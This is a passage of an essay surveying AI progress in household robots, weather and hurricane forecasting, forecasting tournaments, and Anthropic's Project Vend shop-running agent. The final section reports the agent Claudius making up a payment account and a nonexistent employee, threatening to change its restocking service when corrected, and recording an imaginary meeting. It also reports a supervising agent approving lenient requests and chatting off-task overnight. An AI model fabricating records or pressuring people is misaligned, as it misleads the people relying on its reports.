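Physical Intelligence's next large test covered new tasks as well as new rooms. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested a later model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In 14 scenarios, it had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying things away or wiping up a spill. It followed far more of the instructions than the company's earlier models did.

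Ai and colleagues report that the model often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks it trained on, and 60% to 80% of the time at new tasks or at familiar tasks with a new type of robot. They admit that "new" is hard to define. The training data contain so many scenes that they may include something similar, so the true gap in success rates could be larger.

The researchers also set tasks that contradicted the training data. In training, the robot had often put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, and they told it to do the reverse. Earlier models mostly kept sorting the usual way, but the new one could follow the instruction. Its training data showed food being moved only from the fridge to the microwave. To do the opposite, it needed a second model, trained on images and video from the web, to generate a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

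The robot could not do longer jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, from a single command. But a person could talk it through each step, and the researchers could then train the model to generate the same instructions. After that, the robot did the job alone about as well as it had with a coach. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, one of the researchers recalls that half an hour spent improving the explanation raised the success rate of an early air-fryer experiment from 5% to 95%.

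The robot's arms and weights were presumably the same before and after that half hour, so neither its body nor its motor skill can have caused most of the early failures. It had the abilities the job needed but could not combine them from the first explanation, and a few sentences of English fixed this. The problem was closer to a failure of judgement than of dexterity.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, ran the largest test. In September 2026 it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels there. It collected no data in the homes beforehand and did no extra training for them. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese report on the test.

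According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys in the room, and got no credit for putting away only 12. It had to fold each towel completely and put it in a basket, and pull the bedding flat to the top third of the bed. If a person stepped in for safety, the trial counted as a failure. The robot had practised all three chores, but in other places and with other toys, towels and bedding.

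Figure's model, Helix 2.5, was trained from random weights, first on Index, a large collection of recorded human behaviour. A second model with the same design and chore data, but without Index, succeeded 9% of the time. This is good evidence that a robot can learn physical skills from recordings of people. It doesn't show that such recordings work better than the web images and text that Physical Intelligence starts from, because the second model was trained on neither.

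Robots also recover from some of their mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which the robot fails to grasp the last object on the floor, changes its angle and tries again. In another video, it folds four towels almost without error but takes more than five minutes.

Helix 2.5 did about as well in the 30 unfamiliar homes as Figure's previous model did at a single site where the company had collected data. This comparison is less controlled than Physical Intelligence's, because the older model was probably worse in other ways. But it also suggests that unfamiliar surroundings cause fewer of the failures than one might expect. A robot that fails 44% of the time is of little use around the house, and most of its failures may come from ordinary clumsiness.

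A little clumsiness goes a long way in a job with many steps. If a robot has to pick up 14 toys and succeeds with each one 96% of the time, it finishes the room with probability

$$0.96^{14} \approx 0.56$$

To finish 99% of rooms, the robot would have to succeed with each toy about 99.93% of the time, cutting its mistakes from one in 25 to about one in 1,400. The calculation leaves out second attempts, and a robot that notices its mistakes can make more of them and still finish. Even so, a robot can look competent in a short video and be far less reliable than buyers would expect.

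Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, likewise sees progress in adapting to new surroundings but thinks robots are still far from doing household work dependably. The choice of chores probably also makes the robots look more capable than they are. Toys, towels and bedding are soft or sturdy, so dropping one does little harm, but a dropped stack of wet plates could break.

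### A person at the controls

Ai and colleagues also compared their model with people operating the same robot to fold shirts, which helps to separate the effects of the model's decisions from those of the hardware. They had trained the model to fold laundry with small, light arms, then moved it to a pair of longer and much heavier industrial arms that had never been used for folding. The human operators were ten of their most experienced, with an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, and they had never folded a shirt with the heavy arms.

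The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. On a measure that gives credit for partly folded shirts, the operators were somewhat further ahead, at 90.9% to 85.6%. They had evolved brains and had handled clothes since childhood, yet they failed about one time in five, and hardly any of them would fail that often with their own hands. Most of the difference between a person and this robot therefore comes from the arms, pincers and controls, and very little from who or what operates them.

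The result covers one task, and the operators were on their first attempts. They would probably have improved with practice, perhaps faster than the model. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an artificial agent lacks something essential to the task that a living operator has.

The model also made modest changes in technique to suit the arms, which nobody had demonstrated on those arms. On the small robot, people had tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the heavy arms the model gripped the cloth from straight above. In a bagging task, the small robot needed one arm to hold the bag open and the other to put the shirt in. With the longer arms, the model used just one to reach over and drop the shirt in.

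Companies already use such models commercially, with people available to help. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot at a laundry business worked on its own 92% of the time, which leaves about five minutes of human help in every hour. One customer quoted by Physical Intelligence says its success rates have risen with each new model, but it still employs a remote team to step in. A laundry is easier for a robot than a home because the same kind of work arrives at the same table all day.

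### The sense of touch

Brooks thinks the current approach will not lead to dexterity. He accepts that learning from large datasets has transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but argues that each success relied on engineers first putting the data into a suitable form. Before a speech system learns from a microphone signal, engineers usually cut the signal into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies. The structure of image networks imitates part of an animal's visual system, and language models receive text already divided into words and parts of words.

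Engineers could do this because people had been storing and transmitting sound and pictures for a century or more, and writing for far longer, and had learned what a listener or reader needs to receive. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch and play it back to someone else. Brooks concludes that companies training humanoids on video are collecting the wrong data.

A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she drops matches, fumbles and takes about four times as long.

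The woman with numb fingertips does light the match, however, which suggests that sight can make up for some of the lost touch. The experiment doesn't show that a robot could learn the skill without touch, because she could still feel the rest of her hand and had learned to strike matches when her fingertips worked. The argument about preparing data also has exceptions. In the experiments with newborn chicks, transformers learned to recognise objects without the built-in visual structure that Brooks considers so important.

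The evidence most awkward for Brooks comes from a list of 15 household challenges that he cited to show how far robots had to go. The list, by his colleague Benjie Holson, included hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots, which have no force sensors, had done almost all of the first set. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained its model specially for each challenge. By April 2026, the company's general model nearly matched the specially trained versions on several challenges without such training.

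Cameras can often stand in for touch because forces have visible effects. Cloth bunches up, a sponge flattens, and a slipping cup changes its angle. Cameras work less well when the fingers hide the object, or when a lid needs another quarter turn and nothing visibly moves.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that adds touch sensing through the fingertips and also uses cameras in the palms. According to VnExpress' *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, a robot running the model has unscrewed bottle caps, taken single pills out of an organiser when its view was blocked, and dispensed exact amounts from a syringe. The palm cameras may explain much of this success, since they capture what the hand blocks from the head cameras.

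Other researchers are working on the recording problem. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that holds a robot hand about 10 cm from the wearer's own. The robot's fingers move with the wearer's, and sensors in them record what they touch. The wearer feels some of the force at the joints. Brooks calls this a step beyond video but a long way from capturing everything a person feels.

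Brooks's forecast may still be right. He expects more than ten years to pass before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity, and robots with wheels and pincers in laundries don't count against that. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson now also sets harder challenges, such as helping a person carry a coffee table through a door, which depends on feeling which way the other person is pulling. But even if Brooks is right, engineers are already trying to build the sense he says robots lack.

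### Does a body help a model think?

Some supporters of the claim about bodies think that handling things is the basis of understanding them. They therefore expect a model that has controlled a robot to be better at reasoning about the world in general, not only at housework.

Most comparisons so far test the opposite influence, that of general knowledge on physical skill. Black and colleagues trained versions of their model without particular kinds of data. Leaving out web pictures and text made no clear difference to ordinary chores, but it made the robot worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object when someone named them. Leaving out data from other robots made it worse at all the tasks.

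These experiments don't test whether robot data improves reasoning, because the researchers scored only what the robot did. The design of the models is a small hint that engineers expect little benefit. Black and colleagues kept web data in the final stage of training to preserve the model's grasp of language and images, which suggests they worried that learning to move might weaken it. In the later model, corrections to the part that generates smooth movements don't pass back into the larger network that processes text and images. That network still gets some bodily experience, because it learns from a coarser encoding of the same movements.

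A fair test would take two copies of one language model, train one further on robot recordings and the other on the same amount of ordinary video and text, then give both a written exam. Questions like the one about cutting a cucumber with a ruler would be the most revealing, because the answer depends on how objects behave when handled. If the robot-trained copy did better only on those questions, a body would be a useful source of facts about stiffness and weight. If it also did better at mathematics or law, the body claim would have much stronger support. A large effect in mathematics is unlikely, given what models without bodies have already proved.

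### What is still missing

The failures that *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) mentions are mundane: a garment that arrived inside out, an ingredient that didn't stay in its scoop, a part that landed in the wrong position. The companies that use Physical Intelligence's models deal with them all in much the same way, by recording demonstrations, training the model, watching it fail, and using the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, one company had a robot smoothing the rough edges of its own spare parts.

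Variety in the recordings helps more than quantity. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, the model became much worse at simple new tasks. Removing a random fifth did far less harm. They could also use recordings of bad attempts if they labeled each one with its speed, quality and mistakes, and then asked the model for fast work of the highest quality. Without the labels, adding poor recordings could make the model worse.

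This looks like a gap in data and hardware. Robots have improved with more varied homes, more recordings of people and clearer instructions, and expert operators controlling the same arms do little better. These results count against a strong version of the body claim, in which an agent must learn through its own body and its own needs. The heavy arms folded shirts using skills learned on other arms, and the robots that tidied living rooms had no need of their own for a tidy room. A weaker version of the claim is still tenable, because somebody's body had to supply the movements the robots learned from.

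The clearest remaining difference is that people learn from their mistakes as they work. Someone who breaks a glass in a strange kitchen grips the next one differently. A robot can try again from another angle, but it usually makes no lasting improvement until people have noticed the failure, recorded something better and retrained the model. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) proposes robots that would revise their own memories, goals and software as they work, and eventually their bodies. No existing robot does all of this, though parts of it already exist separately. Feng and colleagues treat the rest as engineering work, but they expect changes to the body to be slow because someone has to design, build and test each new one.

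## Forecasting extreme weather and world events

Driverless cars and household robots keep replanning, so they can correct a bad prediction before it does much harm, but a mayor who has to order an evacuation three days before a hurricane arrives can't. The order depends on a forecast of one particular storm, and the atmosphere has most of the features that Landgrebe and Smith think make a system impossible to model. Models fitted to past weather now make the best forecasts of hurricane tracks, and AI systems built on language models now forecast world events as well as the best human forecasters. Both have more trouble with events unlike those in their data, though events can differ from the data in more than one way.

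### Two ways to step the atmosphere forward

A physics model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure in each. Equations for the movement of air, heat and water give the rate at which these quantities change. A supercomputer uses these equations to calculate the state of every box a few minutes later, then a few minutes after that. A single thundercloud is usually smaller than a box, so the model approximates its effects with formulas that scientists have adjusted to match observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading system of this kind, the IFS.

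A purely learned model contains none of these equations. It is a neural network $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, that typically estimates the next state of the atmosphere from the last two:

$$x_{t+\Delta} = f_\theta(x_t,\; x_{t-\Delta})$$

Here $x_t$ lists the weather at every point of a global grid, about a million points in the most detailed models, and $\Delta$ is usually 6 or 12 hours. The model trains on consecutive past states, learning to predict what the atmosphere did next. When forecasting, it takes each output as the next input, so twenty 12-hour steps make a ten-day forecast. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

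Learned weather models still depend a good deal on physics models. Many train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Measurements are patchy, so ECMWF fills the gaps by running a physics model and repeatedly correcting it to fit the observations. Most learned models also get their starting conditions from a system of this kind, and replace the physics model only in calculating how the weather changes from one state to the next.

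Forecasters also need to know how confident to be, so they run a model many times with small differences, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. If a storm passes over Tampa in 15 of 50 runs, the forecast chance of that is 30%. Learned models also need a source of variation between runs. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts each step from random numbers and refines them into a plausible next state, much as a household robot's model refines random numbers into a movement. FGN, the design behind DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, combines four separately trained networks and makes small random changes inside each one.

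### Hurricane tracks

Google DeepMind announced in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that WeatherNext can give an extra day of warning. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), WeatherNext's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The model starts from much the same measurements as the physics models, so the initial error in the forecast-horizon formula is about the same, and the improvement must come from how the model steps the forecast forward in time.

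Staff at the US National Hurricane Center prepare its official forecasts by comparing many models. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September, DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of the season's storms better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. The Center had begun using the model the year before (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*), so its staff could take the model's forecasts into account. On average, their track forecasts would apparently have been more accurate if they had just copied the model's.

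In early October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin. This was impressive, but a random choice between the two places would have been right half the time. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), Lowry also warns against crediting AI models in general with DeepMind's success.

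In a larger test with a similar result, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. For each storm, the researchers turned the positions in an ensemble into a probability map and checked how much probability it had placed where the storm went. On the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN did better than the physics ensemble about 90% of the time, and GenCast did better 78% of the time. Both models' advantage was also larger around cyclones than over the globe as a whole. It should have been smaller around cyclones if the models were good only at forecasting ordinary weather, since cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid in global simulations.

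The two models were worse at peak winds, which they tended to underestimate, while the physics ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. A likely cause is ERA5, which itself underestimates cyclone winds. Developers trained both models on ERA5 and then on more recent ECMWF data, but Chalumeau and colleagues found that the later training had not removed the bias. If ERA5 is the cause, the models have learned an error in their training data, and better records of strong storms should help.

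Learned models have also had trouble with rare storm movements. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reassessed Pangu-Weather, an early learned model from China, on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than the physics models overall but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

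### Removing the strongest storms

None of these comparisons fully controls what a model has seen before. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, did this by deleting storms from the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the records contain no example. They trained one version of FourCastNet, another learned model, on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained a second version on the same data without any cyclones of category 3 or above (sustained winds of more than 110 mph), then tested both on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

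The two versions forecast global weather about equally well, so the usual scores did not reveal any difference between them. But the version trained without strong storms could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. Its training data included many weaker cyclones, but it consistently underestimated the intensity of the strong ones.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data that excluded strong storms from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that basin. They applied what they had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, even though the training data would have allowed them to treat each ocean separately.

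The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 dropped about twice as much rain as any storm in that region in the training data of DeepMind's GraphCast. Sun and colleagues later found that the model had forecast it more than a week ahead. They attribute this to stronger storms of a similar kind elsewhere in the world in its training data, and they found no sign that it had extrapolated from weaker ones.

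Learned models can forecast an event fairly well when it is new to a place but similar events elsewhere are in their data. They can do badly when an event is stronger than anything of its kind in that data. A physics model has an advantage with these stronger events because its basic equations hold at any wind speed, including speeds never recorded.

One remedy is to simulate the missing storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model that let them trace the forecast back to its starting conditions, and calculated which small changes to those conditions would make the storm turn west and hit the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. Repeating this calculation and adjusting the conditions slightly each time produced a storm with a track like Sandy's but a central pressure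 more than 20 hPa lower. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other things. A system trained on these storms would learn any errors in the weather model that produced them, so this works only if that model is accurate for storms nobody has seen.

Other researchers combine learned and physics models. NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale movements of air and uses a neural network for the small-scale processes that physics models can only approximate. In *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025), a fast learned model estimates which runs of a physics-based climate model are heading for an extreme, and computing time then goes to those runs. The physics model still simulates the extreme itself, so the method doesn't rely on the learned model for the part it does worst.

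### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast. HRES had smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. One would expect these errors from models that can't extrapolate beyond their data.

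Wessel and colleagues think much of this result comes from comparing two sorts of forecast. Suppose London will be either 40°C or 30°C in three days, with equal probability, and the old record is 38°C. Engineers trained GraphCast to minimise the average squared error. Forecasting 35°C gives a squared error of 25 either way, while forecasting 40°C gives 0 half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 50. The training therefore favours 35°C, which won't occur, and the forecast contains no record despite a 50% chance of one. Engineers trained Pangu-Weather and FuXi to minimise the average absolute error instead. That favours the median, which the real temperature is equally likely to be above or below, so their forecasts also tend to leave out a record that has less than a 50% chance. HRES follows one possible course of the weather, so it forecasts either 40°C or 30°C and sometimes predicts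 a record. It looks especially good if the researchers examine only the days when records were broken.

It is fairer to compare ensembles, since an ensemble can show the chance of an extreme, for example by putting half its runs at 40°C. Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded everything from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and time of day. For 39% to 45% of these records, every run of the physics ensemble was too cool. The same was true of WeatherNext 2, one of the learned ensembles, for only 9% to 17%. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its record, the real temperature was higher than in any run of the physics ensemble even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles still gave that temperature a fairly high probability.

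A standard statistical correction, fitted to the physics ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, also reduced the ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, partly by overestimating the chance of a record. On a score that also penalises false alarms, WeatherNext 2 did 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble at three days, and the corrected ensemble did 14% better than the uncorrected one.

How well the learned models score also depends on which dataset is used to check their forecasts. ERA5 and ECMWF's more recent operational analysis contain about 623,000 and 796,000 of these records for 2022, counting each place and time separately, but only 317,000 appear in both. The learned ensembles clearly beat the physics ensemble when checked against the operational analysis, but the results are mixed against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against thermometer readings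 from 5,778 weather stations, and the learned ensembles again did better. They still missed about half of the stations' records completely, compared with 62% or 63% for the physics ensemble.

This reply to Zhang and colleagues is convincing for heat, but it covers only a single year and doesn't address cold or wind. It also doesn't contradict Sun's experiment, because although 40°C was new to London, the training data contain many such temperatures from Spain and Iraq. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a weakness in extrapolating beyond the training data.

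### Scoring forecasts of world events

A forecaster who gives an election result a 70% chance may have been right to do so even if the other side wins. One event can't settle it, so tournaments average scores over many questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs seasons in which AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same events. It compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten professionals using

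$$\text{score} = 100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. One question in the spring of 2026 concerned whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May, and the answer turned out to be yes. Suppose the bots had said 80% and the professionals 90%. The bots' score would be $100 \times \ln(0.8/0.9)$, or about −12. Had the answer been no, the teams would have given it 20% and 10%, and the bots would have scored $100 \times \ln(0.2/0.1)$, or about +69. The professionals' extra confidence is therefore worth having only if they are right on such questions more than about 85% of the time.

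The table shows the bots' average scores, which *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists by season. The last column converts each score back into a ratio of probabilities. For example, 82% means the bots typically gave the true outcome 82% as much probability as the professionals did.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the true outcome, relative to the professionals' |
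|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, but that doesn't prove the teams are equal. In the spring, on 99 shared questions, the plausible range ran from a professional lead of nearly 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2. But when Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places in the summer, down from the top nine in the spring.

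The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to both people and machines. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, shows a bot in first place on 20 August, with two others fourth and fifth. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that no AI had won before. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports about fifty questions a season, so luck could play a large part in who comes first. The closing of a 20-point gap within a year is more reliable evidence. The bots were artificial throughout that year, but their language models changed, as did the software that searched for news and combined their answers.

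### How unusual were the questions?

For many of the Metaculus questions, forecasters had to estimate the next value in a familiar series, such as Tesla's quarterly vehicle deliveries, the price of petrol in April, or March's rank among the warmest on record. All the spring questions resolved within months. Two thirds of the yes/no questions resolved as no, and Metaculus reminded its own bots in their instructions that "the world changes slowly most of the time".

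However, knowing that most answers are no helps a forecaster only a little. Someone who gave every yes/no question a 33% chance of yes would beat someone who always said 50% by about 6 points per question. Some questions also had no data series to extend. To forecast the government's dispute with Anthropic, for example, a forecaster had to work out what officials, the company and several courts would do.

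The bots did slightly better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number and slightly worse on the others. This could mean that the bots are good at extending data series and weak at judging one-off events, but Metaculus warns against reading much into the result because there were so few questions of each type.

A second test, ForecastBench, has two separate sets of questions. One comes from databases of prices and other statistics, and the other from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of news events. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the prediction-platform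 questions, which the Institute considers the better test of judgement.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that these questions are hardly novel either, since one is whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, also points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, when the forecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers. The Institute acknowledged that its human baseline is old and planned a new round for the autumn.

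A system may also just copy the betting price. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. If people and machines tie on these questions, it may therefore be only because both stayed close to the market price.

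Good Judgment has one example in which people forecast better than both the market and an AI system. Before the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates at its September 2025 meeting, Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system's estimate briefly fell below 90%. Under the Metaculus formula, a correct forecast of 100% scores about 11 points more than one of 90%, but a wrong forecast of 100% loses infinitely many points. One correct forecast is therefore not enough to show that such confidence is skill.

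AI progress was a better test of forecasting novel events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. Someone who had said 50% would have beaten these forecasters by 230 points on that question. A single miss like this could be chance, but Alexander says that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year. The human forecasters' bodies, evolved brains and life experience did not help them predict the solution.

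### Predicting without a complete model

Landgrebe and Smith claim in premise B2 that nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts a complex system. This is too strong if a five-day hurricane forecast counts as a prediction. They can reply that such a forecast is only partial, but by their own definition a forecast is adequate if its errors don't matter for its purpose, and one accurate enough to evacuate the right stretch of coast meets that definition.

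A model also doesn't have to reproduce everything the atmosphere does. The meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather, a learned model, lacked the butterfly effect, because tiny changes to the starting conditions didn't grow very quickly at first as they do in a physics model. Anyone relying on Pangu-Weather to study predictability would wrongly conclude that perfect measurements would let us forecast the weather indefinitely far ahead. But when the starting errors were as large as those of real instruments, its forecasts behaved much like those of a physics model.

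Landgrebe and Smith's argument that averages mislead about individual cases in non-ergodic systems is also weaker here than in their coin game. A forecast based on the average path of all hurricanes would have been little help to Destin. Although a learned model uses averages in training, it starts its forecast from the present state of a particular storm and the air around it.

B2 still has some force for events unlike any in the past, but that doesn't show that an artificial origin is the obstacle. The model best suited to forecasting a storm stronger than any on record is a physics model, which is also a computer program with no body and nothing at stake. No animal can forecast such a storm five days ahead, and people do it by running the program. The weakness that Sun and colleagues found comes from learning from examples alone, and equations can make up for it when they are known.

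Nobody has equations like that for elections or company decisions. People and language models both have to reason from cases that seem similar, and both can choose the wrong ones. World events also respond to what people do about them, whereas a hurricane's path doesn't depend on the evacuation order. A shop's sales depend on its prices, for example, so an agent that acts has to forecast the result of each choice it could make. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on these "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind the best human forecasters. The Institute is now studying the problem with a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision, and see what difference it makes.

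## An AI agent running a small shop

An agent that runs a shop has to predict how customers will respond when it changes a price, and those customers may be trying to trick it. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put one of Anthropic's Claude language models in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. People did the physical work, so the model should have done fairly well if agents fail mainly because they lack a body. The job was also long and loosely defined, which makes it a good test of the claim that an agent needs something at stake.

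### What the agent controlled

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was instructed to make a profit and told that it owned a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It could search the web and email wholesalers, and it talked to customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, on Slack. It couldn't see the shelves, but it could ask Andon Labs to inspect them. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also played the part of the wholesaler.

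A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a month of shop business wouldn't fit. Claudius therefore had a tool for keeping notes, for example on its balance and expected cash flow. Information that it didn't write down, or didn't look up again, didn't affect its next decision.

### Tungsten cubes at a loss

Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers when someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But it lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

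Customers also talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, which other customers cited to get lower prices. It gave employees 25% off, although they were about 99% of its customers. If a shop buys a drink for $2 and normally sells it for $2.50, a 25% discount turns a 50-cent profit into a loss of about 12 cents. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

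Claudius also missed easy profits. Someone offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which together cost $15 online, and it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Most of these situations were familiar ones. Customers ask for discounts in every shop, and a model that can do algebra can subtract a cost from a price, so unpredictable surroundings can't explain the losses. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in so easily because it was trained to be a helpful assistant. If so, the agent's priorities were at fault, though poor records also caused some of the losses.

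One strange failure began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. After a real employee pointed out the error, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and wrote that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then identified the date as April Fool's Day, recorded an imaginary meeting at which security had explained the episode as a prank, and resumed running the shop.

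Claudius's mistake about having a body is the failure that most plausibly comes from its origin, since a human manager might invent an excuse but would hardly make that mistake. Claudius may have made it because it learned from text written by people, in which shopkeepers can usually deliver a parcel in person. This is a guess, as Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. Anthropic notes that Claudius had discovered some real deceptions in the set-up, such as messages that it had been told were emails but that went through Slack.

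### Checklists and an AI boss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers the second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. Neither had special training in running a shop.

The new tools dealt with gaps in the records. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had software for tracking customers and orders. It could also set itself reminders, check prices and delivery times with a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. It still needed a person's help to buy anything.

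Anthropic also made Claudius follow a procedure, with instructions to research the price and delivery date before answering a request. Previously, it had tended to answer at once with a low price and an optimistic date. Prices went up and waits got longer, but they were realistic, and Anthropic counts the procedure among its most effective changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, even as the business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Since the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same period, nobody can say how much each one contributed to the improvement.

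Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, to pressure it to perform, but this worked less well. Although discounts fell by about 80%, Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost more than discounts. Some mornings, staff found that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

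Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared blind spots, much as Waymo's cars do. A third agent, which only designed and ordered branded clothing and gifts, was more useful because it had a separate job. It even made a profit on some of the tungsten cubes after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them.

### Customers who lie

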